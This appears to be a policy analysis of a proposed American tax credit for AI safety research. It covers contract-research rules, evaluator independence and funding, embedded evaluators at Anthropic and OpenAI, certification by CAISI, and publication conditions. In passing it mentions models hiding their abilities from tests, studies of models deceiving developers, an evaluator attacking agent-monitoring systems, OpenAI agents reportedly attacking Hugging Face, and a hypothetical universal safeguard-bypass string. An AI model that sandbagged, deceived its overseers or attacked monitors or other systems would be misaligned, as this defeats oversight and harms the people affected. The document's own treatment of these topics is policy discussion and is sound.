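| Who does the research | Share that counts | Qualifying expenditure | Credit at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contractor | 65% | $2.6m | $650,000 |
| Research consortium | 75% | $3m | $750,000 |
| University, federal laboratory or small business, if the energy rule covered AI | 100% | $4m | $1m |

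A company can sometimes count more by hiring a contractor than by doing the work itself, even though only 65% of the payment counts. In an example from the IRS, a contractor charges $300, which covers $90 of labour, $20 of supplies, $50 of depreciation, $40 of overhead and a $100 fee. The customer counts 65% of that, or $195. A company that did the same work itself could count only the $110 for labour and supplies. But a safety credit that also covered computing and depreciation would count most of the cost of in-house work, so a 65% share would give developers a reason to test their own models instead of hiring outsiders.

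A separate rule covers payments to universities and some scientific nonprofits for basic research. The U.S. Code defines basic research as original investigation without "a specific commercial objective". That definition suits exploratory interpretability better than the business component condition does. A company gets a tax credit for 20% of its payments above a base amount, and the rest counts as contract research. For any company founded after 1983, the base is at least half of the year's payments. If Matrix paid a university $2 million to study flattery, its credit under this rule would be at most $200,000.

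### Conditions on the contract

A payment for contract research counts only if the company signed the agreement before the work began, has to pay even if the research fails, and has a right to the results, though not necessarily an exclusive one. A stricter standard, "substantial rights", helps determine whether the contractor can claim its own credit.

The first two conditions would suit safety evaluations. If Matrix could read a report before deciding whether to pay for it, the evaluator would have a reason to write a flattering one. Payment that depends on success causes the same problem. Suppose Matrix offers an evaluator $2 million plus a $1 million bonus if the model passes. Section 41 would exclude the bonus but still count 65% of the fixed fee. A safety credit should exclude the whole contract, because the bonus gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient on every test.

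Payments that depend on success don't count as contract research, but bounties need an exception. Matrix might offer the public $20,000 for each new way around its safeguards. Without an exception, none of these payments would count, even though they reward people for finding faults.

Section 41 also excludes research to the extent that someone else funds it, which limits how much two companies can claim for the same work. eCFR's *Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986* gives the details, and it still governs funded research despite its title. In one example, a customer pays a contractor $120 for research that costs the contractor $150, and $126 of that cost would otherwise qualify. The contractor can't claim anything if it keeps no rights to the results. If it keeps the right to use them, it can claim $6 of the cost, or $25.20 if its records are good enough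 to spread the customer's payment across all its costs.

This exclusion matters to a commercial evaluator but hardly affects a nonprofit one that owes no income tax. The exclusion for foreign research also applies to contracts, so if an evaluator did a quarter of the work in London, that quarter of Matrix's payment wouldn't count.

### Does a right to the results undermine independence?

An evaluator is useful to the public partly because it can publish findings that the developer would prefer to hide. The IRS requires contract research to be "on behalf of" the company paying for it, but a contract could let the developer use the findings and still leave the evaluator free to publish them.

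The condition causes more trouble when the evaluator needs to withhold something from the developer. Suppose the evaluator writes 500 questions to test whether a model is hiding its abilities. If Matrix's right to the results includes the questions, Matrix could train its next model on them, which would make the test useless. A safety credit should let the evaluator withhold its test materials.

Under the business component condition, Matrix must also intend to use the research to improve a product or process. An evaluator that compares the safeguards of five developers may be working mainly for regulators and the public, so Matrix's share of the bill might not qualify.

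But section 41's main weakness is that it doesn't reward independence. Matrix can count 65% of what it pays for a report whether or not it can suppress the report.

### How evaluators are paid

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers, which give it free use of their models. Its earlier donation policy was less strict. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, said it was open to donations from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. Barnes also listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives.

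METR has grown while refusing developers' money. In August 2026, it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. It also does work that developers might otherwise pay for. Earlier that year, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic would have had no payment to METR for this work to claim under section 41.

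Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It cited fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Apollo has evaluated models for all the major labs, but it doesn't appear to publish what they pay. A company that hopes to sell software to developers has a reason not to offend them, though Apollo says it has adopted governance rules to protect its mission.

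Developers also have power over evaluators they don't pay. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between developers and evaluators, who have no uniform rules to rely on. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who started an institute to promote independent audits, said companies "kind of write their own rules" for outside testing (Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026)).

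### The September 2026 pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model's training instead of only testing the finished product. Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

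Anthropic has since given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

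Anthropic's first named partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while nonprofits in its pilots would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* later reported that Anthropic's standard for independence includes having no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. Accenture wouldn't appear to meet the funding requirement.

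OpenAI signed agreements in November with the evaluators METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

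Relations between staff and outside evaluators are already tense. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this.

### Three changes to the contract rules

**Dropping the rights condition.** A safety credit could count payments to approved evaluators whether or not the developer has a right to the results. It would need other conditions in return:

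- The developer agrees a fixed fee before the work starts.
- It can't veto publication, and it can redact only kinds of information named in the contract.
- The evaluator holds no shares in the developer and does no other significant business with it.

METR's publication terms at Anthropic would meet the second condition, but SecureBio's wouldn't. Accenture would probably fail the third. Unlike section 41, these conditions would give developers a financial reason to offer better terms.

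Developers could instead pay into a pooled fund whose independent board chose the evaluators. This would address a concern, which Reuters attributes to experts, that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Congress has already created a similar arrangement for energy research. A company gets a credit for 20% of everything it gives an energy research consortium, including plain contributions, without subtracting a base amount. The consortium needs at least five unrelated funders, and none can provide more than half of its money for energy research in a year.

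Those limits would be hard to meet in AI because there are so few frontier developers. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so a fund that relied on them would not qualify if two stayed out. The limit on each payer could also deny the credit to companies that stayed within it. If Matrix gave $21 million and four others gave $5 million each, Matrix would have provided just over half, and all five would lose the credit. A safety credit should reduce only Matrix's claim.

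A fund also has a free-rider problem. With a 25% credit, Matrix would still pay 75 cents of each dollar it contributed, and it would benefit from much of the research even if it contributed nothing. Even if an evaluator no longer depended on Matrix for money, it would still need Matrix to give it access.

**A higher rate.** The simplest change would be to count 100% of payments for independent work, as Congress does for some energy research. This would remove the advantage of in-house testing. Congress could go further with, for example, a 35% credit, which would raise Matrix's credit on its $4 million contract from $1 million to $1.4 million. But a higher credit would make evaluators more dependent on fees from the companies they assess, and developers could spend the extra money on the most lenient evaluator that qualified.

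A payment to an outside evaluator should count only if the work meets the credit's definition of safety research, even if the evaluator is independent. Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI, for example, includes monitoring and debugging training runs, which might make a model more capable as well as safer.

Counting independent work in full, under the conditions above, is probably the best of these options, and a pooled fund could be a second route to the same credit. But a credit for payments won't help an evaluator that charges nothing, whatever the rate. In that case, the law should count the developer's own costs of supporting the evaluation. Suppose Matrix assigns four engineers, at $500,000 each, to help an unpaid evaluator, and spends $3 million on computing for its tests. Section 41 probably wouldn't cover these costs, because the research isn't being done for Matrix. A safety credit that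 covered them would be worth $1.25 million, and none of that money would go to the evaluator. The credit should exclude office space, because Matrix could easily inflate its value.

### Gifts of computing and model access

Section 41 requires basic research payments to be in cash, and free tokens aren't a payment to a contractor either. Yet access to models may be what an evaluator needs most. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from AI Futures Project, would require developers to use a minimum share of their computing, perhaps 25%, for openly published safety research or donate it to outside safety nonprofits.

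The gift is hard to value. Suppose Matrix gives an evaluator the 100 billion tokens from the earlier example, which cost $300,000 to process but would sell for $1 million. A 25% credit based on the customer price would be worth $250,000, most of what the gift cost Matrix. If Matrix could also deduct $1 million as a charitable gift, it would save another $210,000 in tax and make a profit by giving tokens away.

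Federal tax law generally allows no charitable deduction for donated services or the free use of property, so Matrix usually could not deduct the access it donates. A safety credit should be based on the $300,000 cost of providing that access rather than the price customers pay, which would make the credit $75,000. Cost is also the only practical measure for an unreleased model, which has no customer price. The credit should cover only the tokens an evaluator actually uses, or Matrix could claim for a generous allowance that nobody needed.

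A developer could still use free access as leverage. If Matrix can cut off an evaluator's tokens after a critical report, the evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism. To claim the credit, Matrix should have to commit in advance to providing access for a fixed period. If a model is on public sale, an evaluator can avoid the problem by buying access with cash from someone else. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and the research group can use that money to buy what it needs.

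At present, a developer's payment is unlikely to earn both the research credit and a charitable deduction. The credit requires the developer to have a right to the results, and a payment made in return for that right isn't simply a gift. If a safety credit dropped this requirement, a cash gift could earn both. That isn't necessarily too generous, since researchers' wages already get both a deduction and the research credit. A safety credit could treat a gift like a fee and reduce the deduction by the amount of the credit.

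Since 2026, companies have been able to deduct only the part of their charitable gifts that exceeds 1% of their taxable income, up to a limit of 10%. If Matrix had $1 billion of taxable income and its only charitable gift was $4 million to an evaluator, it couldn't deduct any of the gift. A $4 million fee would normally be fully deductible, saving Matrix $840,000 in tax. Without a credit for gifts, Matrix would therefore have a strong tax reason to hire an evaluator instead of donating to one.

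Developers might also relabel donations they already make. Section 41 guards against this for universities by raising the base for basic research payments if a company cuts its general giving. But it compares current gifts with average gifts in the early 1980s, so the safeguard has no effect on a company that didn't exist then. A safety credit would need a more recent comparison, such as the developer's average giving in the three years before the law passed.

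## Who should decide borderline claims?

A technical agency should decide whether a borderline project is safety research, and the IRS should check what the project cost. For an American credit, the best candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models. CAISI would need more staff and some protection from political pressure. A panel of outside researchers should hear appeals, and developers should be able to get a decision before they spend the money.

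### Why not leave it to the IRS?

Under the research credit, a company decides for itself which projects qualify, claims the credit on its tax return and keeps records in case the IRS asks for them. The IRS generally has three years after the company files to demand more tax. If an examiner rejects a claim, the company can appeal within the IRS and then go to court.

This approach is cheap to run, but it is a poor fit for a safety credit. Arbel wants the credit to influence research directors' plans. If a director thinks her project has a 60% chance of keeping a 25% credit, the credit is worth about 15% to her. The decision may come years later, after the model is obsolete and the researchers have moved to a competitor.

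Uncertainty is less of a problem for a company that claims the credit for work it had already planned. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the IRS audits Matrix's $10 million credit for ordinary RLHF and wins. With a 20% penalty, Matrix would pay $3.6 million on average and keep the other $6.4 million. It might avoid the penalty if it had a reasonable legal argument for its description.

Narotzki notes that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept in their draft that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI, and may need extensive retraining or help from outside experts.

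### Norway approves projects first

In Norway, a company needs approval from the Research Council, a government funding agency, before it can claim SkatteFUNN, a research tax credit worth 19% of a project's eligible costs. The council's *How to apply for SkatteFUNN?* says it guarantees a decision in the same year only if the application arrives before September 1. A company that applies later and is still waiting at the end of the year loses the deduction for the project's first year.

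The Research Council of Norway's *What happens when the application is approved?* describes the remaining steps. The company keeps separate accounts for the project, reports significant changes and, if the project runs for several years, files a status report by March 1 each year. It then claims its costs on its tax return, using an ID number that links them to an approved part of the project. A company that owes no tax gets a payment instead. If the council rejects an application, the company normally has three weeks to appeal.

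The Research Council of Norway received 2,644 applications in 2024 and approved 79% of them as research, according to its *Porteføljeanalyse 2025* (2025). About one in five failed a check that an American company would face only in an audit. The approval rate doesn't show how many of the council's decisions were right.

An AI safety credit would have far fewer applicants. If five developers each submitted 40 projects a year, the certifier would get 200 applications, less than a tenth of Norway's total. At 80 hours per project, reviewing them would take 16,000 hours, or about nine full-time reviewers. At $150 an hour, the review would cost $2.4 million. If projects averaged $1 million, a 25% credit would cost $50 million, so the review would add about 5% to the cost of the credit. Reviewing only borderline projects would cost less.

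Prior approval doesn't prevent every abuse, because a certifier can approve an honest plan and never learn that the company spent the money on something else. Norway's finance ministry changed SkatteFUNN in 2020, partly to stop abuse and partly to simplify the scheme, despite opposition from companies and tax advisers (International Tax Review's *Norway*).

### Australia and Canada check after the work

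Australia divides the job between two agencies. A company registers its research activities with the industry department within ten months of the end of its financial year, then claims the costs through the tax office. The department can examine registered activities later and find that they don't qualify. A company that wants certainty can ask the department for an advance finding, which binds the tax office. A company that disagrees with a finding can ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal.

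Dividing the work this way is sensible, since an expert on machine learning may know nothing about payroll records. But a company that doesn't request an advance finding has the same problem as an American company, and also has to deal with two agencies.

Canada's tax agency employs both scientific and financial reviewers. Research and technology advisors, who have scientific or engineering backgrounds, read a company's project descriptions, question its staff and sometimes visit its laboratory. Financial reviewers check the costs. The company can formally object to the result and then appeal to the Tax Court of Canada.

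In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government announced that, from April 2026, companies could choose to have projects approved before claiming a tax credit for them. It said this would cut the time for reviewing approved projects' costs from 180 days to 90. Canada already had technical reviewers, so adding advance approval suggests that expertise alone doesn't give companies enough certainty.

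### Two American health credits

The orphan drug credit already relies on a decision by an agency other than the IRS. A company can count only the clinical testing costs it incurs after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designates the drug as a treatment for a rare disease. To get the designation, the company submits a scientific case that the drug might work and evidence that the disease affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. A more common disease can qualify if the company has no reasonable prospect of recovering its costs. The FDA aims to respond within 90 days. The IRS still checks the rest of the claim.

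The FDA judges only the drug's promise at this stage and decides much later whether it works. It can also count patients, whereas CAISI would have no comparable number for deciding whether a project is alignment research or product development. Even with patient counts, the FDA hasn't always reviewed applications consistently. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office found that FDA reviewers didn't always record or fully evaluate the information they were supposed to consider.

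Congress tried a faster version in 2010, with a $1 billion credit for small companies developing new treatments. The credit covered half of what they invested in 2009 and 2010. Companies had one month to apply, in June and July 2010. Health officials judged whether each project had a reasonable potential to produce a new therapy, cut long-term health costs or significantly advance a cure for cancer. The IRS issued the awards that autumn.

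The officials showed that they could review thousands of projects in a few months. But nearly 3,000 companies shared the money, and the officials approved so many projects that none received more than about $244,000. Companies had also already done much of the spending that the credit rewarded, and a safety credit shouldn't copy that timing.

### Attestation and the role of NIST

An attestation is a formal statement that a claim is true, made by someone who can be held responsible if it isn't. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would combine attestation with audits. According to Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), a summary of the draft article, the IRS would build on its experience of judging research claims, companies would have to supply detailed safety documentation, and examiners would use emerging industry benchmarks.

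The documentation would help most, because a research director who has to sign a project description may be less willing than a tax department to exaggerate it. Benchmarks are less reliable because many of them track general capability. The approach also leaves the IRS to decide whether a well-documented project is really about safety, the judgment it is least equipped to make.

Arbel's proposed customer credit would need certification too, and the government would update the requirements every six or twelve months. Separately, an attestation body would keep a public leaderboard of which organisations solved recognised safety problems first. If Congress created such bodies, they could also review research claims, though reviewing research is different from certifying a finished product.

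Haykel gives NIST only an advisory role. It would help to write the rules, but the IRS would still apply them to Matrix's project.

### The candidates

| Candidate | Expertise | Conflicts of interest | Access to secret work | Staff | Political exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strong on testing | Needs developers' cooperation | Good, with legal authority | Would need more | High |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong on testing | Needs developers' cooperation | Difficult for US tax claims | Has its own work to do | High, as a foreign body |
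| Private auditors | Varies | Developers usually pay them | Depends on the contract | Short of skilled people | Lower |
| Panel of researchers | Strongest on new methods | Jobs, grants and rivalries | Needs secure facilities | Part-time | Depends on who appoints it |
| Federally funded research centre | Varies | Depends on government contracts | Good | Has other duties | Moderate |

CAISI has already tested models for developers before release, and it can work with government specialists on weapons and cybersecurity. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the government doesn't yet have developers' frontier methods or talent. The paper analyses an OpenAI proposal for CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release, and concludes that such a requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Reviewing research plans is a smaller job,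 but it would compete for the same people.

OpenAI also proposed that CAISI develop its methods together with the companies it would measure. That might be the quickest way to learn, but the companies would influence the standards for their own tax credits. Khan warns that when a body keeps updating its standards, whichever party knows the technology best has a continuous opportunity to influence them. CAISI should consult developers in public but decide individual claims without them.

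Politics is a bigger worry. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration changed its name and mission. A later administration could change both again, perhaps halfway through a five-year research project. Congress could reduce the risk by putting the definition in the statute, giving the chief reviewer a fixed term and making each approval last as long as the project.

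The UK AI Security Institute has similar expertise, and it would be the natural adviser if Britain introduced a safety credit. Congress is unlikely to let a foreign government decide which American companies get a tax break, but the institute could still help train reviewers or comment on the criteria.

**Private auditors** would avoid some of the political risk. The FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the idea by comparing it to financial auditing, in which a public company doesn't judge its own accounts. But public companies pay their auditors, and an AI auditor that rejected a $40 million claim would cost its client $10 million. The IRS should therefore assign the auditor, and the developer should pay a fixed fee to the government.

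A market in AI auditing is also hard to build quickly. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a British government analysis found that independent assurance firms had trouble getting information and faced skills shortages. California's 2026 law creating a registry of AI auditors may make auditors easier to find, but a listing doesn't prove that an auditor can distinguish a useful interpretability study from product work. Khan thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessor might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

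A panel of researchers would know the most about new methods, but its members might have worked for the claimant, want to work for it, or believe its whole approach to safety is mistaken. They would have to disclose their interests and stay out of cases involving recent employers or funders. Using several reviewers would reduce the effect of individual errors. If three reviewers each had an independent 80% chance of being right, a majority would be right about 90% of the time. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because researchers in the same field often share blind spots.

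A fifth option is to use federally funded research and development centres, which are independently run but work mainly for the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recommends using them to assess standards for evaluating frontier AI. The proposal concerns classified testing under an executive order, not tax, but these centres are used to handling secrets, and CAISI could borrow their staff when it had too many applications.

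### Getting access to secret work

A certifier needs to see commercially sensitive research plans. Federal law generally prevents the IRS from sharing a company's tax information with outsiders, so Congress should either authorise the IRS to share it with the certifier or have developers apply directly to CAISI, as Norwegian companies apply to the Research Council. Reviewers could read the most sensitive documents on the developer's own computers and take away only their notes.

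Technology can help with some of the evidence. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The developer can keep its model secret and the auditor its test questions, while the hardware produces a signed record of what ran. This could prove that Matrix's model got the score it reported, but not that Matrix did the work to make the model safer.

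Developers will also disagree with reviewers about what has to stay secret. For safety reports, Khan suggests that companies file a complete confidential version with a regulator and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over redactions. CAISI could handle research plans the same way. A developer that won't show reviewers enough to reach a decision shouldn't get the credit.

### What if nobody agrees on the measures?

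Khan's most serious objection to OpenAI's proposal is that it depends on measurements that don't exist. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems improving themselves, and even tests for cyber and biological weapons abilities are unsettled. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour can't verify the safety claims that governance now requires. Without agreed measures, a certifier might rely on its own taste or the developer's reputation.

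The objection is stronger against a licence to release a model than against a tax credit. An agency that licenses releases has to decide whether a model is safe enough, while CAISI only has to decide whether a research project addresses a named harm and whether anyone could learn something about that harm from the experiment. A reviewer can decide both without knowing how to measure loss of control, and research into how to measure it should be among the easiest projects to approve.

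Reviewers will still disagree, as the people who labelled papers for the Emerging Technology Observatory did. Before the credit begins, CAISI could test its written criteria by having three reviewers separately judge the same 50 completed projects. If the reviewers often disagreed, CAISI could rewrite the criteria before any money depended on them.

Complete agreement could take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. A safety credit could start with the clearest fields and send the rest to reviewers. But if reviewers couldn't agree on most projects in a field even after CAISI had revised the criteria, the credit should exclude that field.

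### One claim, from application to appeal

Suppose Matrix wants to train a "critic", a model that finds mistakes in another model's work. Human supervisors could use it to catch hidden security flaws in code, and Matrix could also use it to improve its coding assistant. The project will cost $12 million.

1. **Application.** Matrix applies before the work starts. It names the harm, describes the experiments and lists any planned products. The head of the project signs the application.
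2. **Review.** CAISI assigns two reviewers with no recent ties to Matrix. They read the plan and question the researchers separately from the tax department. If the two disagree, a third joins them.
3. **Draft decision.** After 45 days, the reviewers divide the budget. They treat $6 million for experiments with human supervisors as safety work, $4 million for training the critic as work that serves both purposes, and $2 million for adding it to the coding assistant as ineligible. Matrix has ten days to correct any errors.
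4. **Certificate.** CAISI issues its decision by day 60. If the law counts 10% of shared costs, Matrix can claim $6.4 million, for a credit of $1.6 million.
5. **Appeal.** Matrix argues that all $4 million of the training is safety work, which would raise its credit to $2.5 million. Three outside researchers hear the appeal within another 60 days. They find that $1 million pays for training the critic only on hidden security flaws, and move that amount into the safety category. Matrix can now claim $7.3 million, for a credit of about $1.8 million.
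6. **Tax return.** Matrix reports any major change to CAISI and claims what it actually spent. The IRS can check the costs and whether Matrix did the work it described, but it can't reopen the decision that such work qualifies.

The 60-day deadline needs a rule for when CAISI misses it. Under OpenAI's proposal for testing models, a developer could release its model if CAISI ran late, which Khan considers a weakness. In Norway, a late applicant can lose a year of relief. A safety credit could avoid both problems by counting costs from the date of the application if CAISI later approves the project. Matrix could start work at its own risk, and CAISI wouldn't have to approve a project just because the deadline had passed.

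If Matrix itself finds that it charged $500,000 of product work to the project, it should repay the $125,000 credit with interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours that reduce penalties for companies that find violations through regular audits, report them promptly and fix them. The same rule would suit Matrix, unless it had hidden the product plans from its reviewers.

If Matrix disagreed with the panel's decision, it could go to court. Normally, a company can challenge the IRS in the Tax Court only after the agency has proposed more tax, which might be years after the project ended. Congress has made an exception for charities, which can ask a court to rule on their tax-exempt status if the IRS denies it. A safety credit should include a similar right, so that Matrix could get a ruling on the critic during the research.

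## Should a developer have to publish its results to claim the credit?

A developer should normally have to publish its results to claim the credit. Publication would spread useful safety methods and let outsiders see what the government had paid for. It would also discourage claims for valuable capabilities research, because rivals could copy the results. But it would not discourage claims for ordinary product work that contains few secrets, so the law would still have to define safety research.

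### The condition in the American proposal

Under the memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a developer would have to publish its findings, "subject to appropriate security considerations and redaction protocols". Haykel argues that publication would let other people working on AI use the findings and let third parties judge whether the credit was paying for meaningful research. Treasury and the IRS would set the standard for these publications.

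The case for sharing findings is strong. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, argues that developers increasingly need access to shared knowledge, tools and safeguards to protect the public. If Matrix spends $2 million on a better way to detect deception and four rivals adopt it, five companies' models benefit from one $500,000 credit.

Checking the research is harder, because a published paper may leave out what a reader would need. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) observes that in most machine-learning research, researchers are expected to disclose more when their claims are more important, but in frontier safety the reverse is often true. Matrix might report that a safeguard blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons but keep the requests, the model and the scoring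 rules secret, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

The memo doesn't specify who would approve redactions, or whether a developer could redact trade secrets as well as dangerous details. OpenAI's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, lets the company redact or summarise its published results to protect "intellectual property or safety". If a tax law used equally broad wording, a developer could withhold almost anything of commercial value and still get the credit.

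Redaction can slow outside scrutiny. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR evaluator describes a report on the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models. The companies could redact whatever they chose, so for months only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations it had missed.

### Publication in place of a definition

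The AI Futures Project would use publication to avoid defining safety research precisely. In its August 2026 proposal for slowing frontier development, the group argues that regulators will struggle to separate safety from capabilities research, because developers know far more about the work than regulators do and most projects mix the two. A regulator could instead check whether the developer had published the work. A developer that did capabilities research under this rule would pay for all the computing and share the benefits with all its competitors.

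The group would apply the rule to a legal minimum for safety research, measured as a share of each developer's computing:

1. The minimum starts at about 5%, low enough that the government could accept all of it going to capabilities research.
2. The developer publishes the results of everything it runs on that computing. It also publishes the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
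3. Researchers can ask outside auditors to approve more redactions case by case. The auditors see the full records and make sure that the developer publishes any capabilities progress.
4. The government adjusts the rules until they seem to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress. It then raises the minimum to about 25%.

Even 5% could require a large increase. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. If research used half of the company's total computing, safety would get only 3% of the total.

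The group spent less than a week on its proposals and is unsure how best to implement this one. It worries that companies wouldn't use their newest code and algorithms in experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant. It thinks another version is competitive with its own. In that version, auditors would check that the computing goes to safety research and estimate what any capabilities insights are worth to the developer. Developers wouldn't have to publish, but someone would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. The group recommends a pilot with a minimum of 5% to 20%, partly to work out the publication rules.

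It also assumes that safety research would still advance capabilities if published. In its forecasts, putting 25% of computing into published safety research advances capabilities as much as using another 5% on them directly. This spillover of one-fifth is the same as in Gan's model.

### Would the argument work for a voluntary credit?

The argument is weaker for a credit because a developer can choose which projects to claim for. With a 25% credit, Matrix would receive $2.5 million for a $10 million project, so it will publish only if secrecy is worth less than that. If the project produces a training method that would give Matrix a $20 million advantage over its rivals, it will keep the method secret and give up the credit. This is the result the AI Futures Project expects from a publication condition.

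The condition works much less well for ordinary capabilities research. In an earlier example, Matrix relabelled $40 million of planned RLHF as alignment research and gained $9.5 million after paying for the paperwork. If its rivals already used similar methods, publishing might cost Matrix only $1 million in lost advantage, leaving it with a gain of $8.5 million. The publication condition would therefore exclude the most valuable capabilities research but let through the routine work that developers could most easily relabel.

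Publication could still embarrass Matrix, because readers would see that its "alignment" project had mostly rewarded helpful answers. The METR evaluator on Planned Obsolescence points out that researchers at competing companies have the most relevant expertise, and the best incentives, to call out bad practice. To help them do so, each paper should state that the developer claimed the tax credit for the work and how much the project cost.

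A developer could also wait for the results before deciding what to claim. Suppose Matrix runs ten projects at $10 million each, and one of them unexpectedly makes its models much cheaper to train. Matrix could publish the other nine, collect $22.5 million and keep the valuable result to itself. The law could require Matrix to commit to publishing all ten before the projects begin, and deny it the whole $25 million if it withholds one without permission. Keeping one result secret would then cost Matrix $25 million in credit instead of $2.5 million. The rule might also discourage Matrix from applying for the credit, so Congress could enforce it separately for each field of research.

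Requiring publication would lead to fewer claims for capabilities research, but the remaining claims could do more to speed up the whole industry, because every rival could use the published advances. The AI Futures Project has a similar concern about foreign competitors. It favours making all AI research public under an agreement with China, but would limit the requirement to safety research if the United States acted alone. It says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

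### Research that is hard to publish

**Findings that would help attackers.** Suppose Matrix discovers a string of characters that gets past the safeguards of every major chatbot. Publishing it immediately would endanger the public, but publishing nothing would leave other developers unaware of the problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes levels of disclosure. At one level, researchers announce that a result exists, explain why they are withholding the details, and release them later. The paper compares this to drug research, in which companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but not how to make the drug. Matrix could similarly publish how it searched for attacks and how often they worked, but not the attacks themselves.

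**Research on secret models.** A developer may need to test a safety method on its latest model. Matrix could publish the method, the test cases and the results without revealing the model's architecture, as the AI Futures Project's exceptions would allow. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment without the model, so for important claims Matrix could give an independent evaluator access and let the evaluator publish whether it got the same result. If the law required Matrix to release everything, it would probably run the study on an old model instead.

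**Trivial papers** are a risk because the credit would depend on what a developer spent rather than what it learned. Matrix could spend $10 million on a project and publish three pages. Requiring more papers wouldn't help. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Delaney and colleagues' review noted that counting papers ignores their quality and can miss valuable work that isn't a paper. A tool that other developers can run may be more useful than an article about it. The law should require enough detail for a specialist to understand what the researchers tried and found, including experiments that failed. An examiner could compare the publication with the plan the certifier approved.

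The AI Futures Project's argument assumes that competitors will share the benefits, so it is weaker for **results that rivals can't use**. Suppose Matrix finds a way to speed up training that works only on chips it designed. It could publish all the code and collect the credit without losing its advantage over rivals. Excluding this work would require a rule against claiming the credit for research that makes training faster, whether or not the developer publishes it.

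**Findings that would damage the developer** may be the hardest to get published. Suppose Matrix spends $4 million studying whether its chatbot makes lonely users more isolated, and finds that it does. The credit is worth $1 million, but families could use the paper in lawsuits that cost Matrix far more, so Matrix would have a strong reason to give up the credit and withhold the study. A public register listing the aim of each approved project at the start would let outsiders notice missing results. But Matrix could avoid the register by never applying for the credit, so a publication requirement might do little to get this kind of research published.

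Developers that forgo the credit to keep a profitable safety method secret are less of a concern. If banks will pay more for a chatbot with Matrix's defence against fraud, Matrix already has a reason to develop that defence. But other chatbots remain easier to misuse for fraud if the defence stays secret.

### How much safety research do developers publish now?

No one appears to have measured what share of developers' safety research leads to a publication. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted 2,328 safety papers, of which 107 had authors from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. The three developers together contributed to at most about 10% of the papers. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers. The count omits preprints and blog posts.

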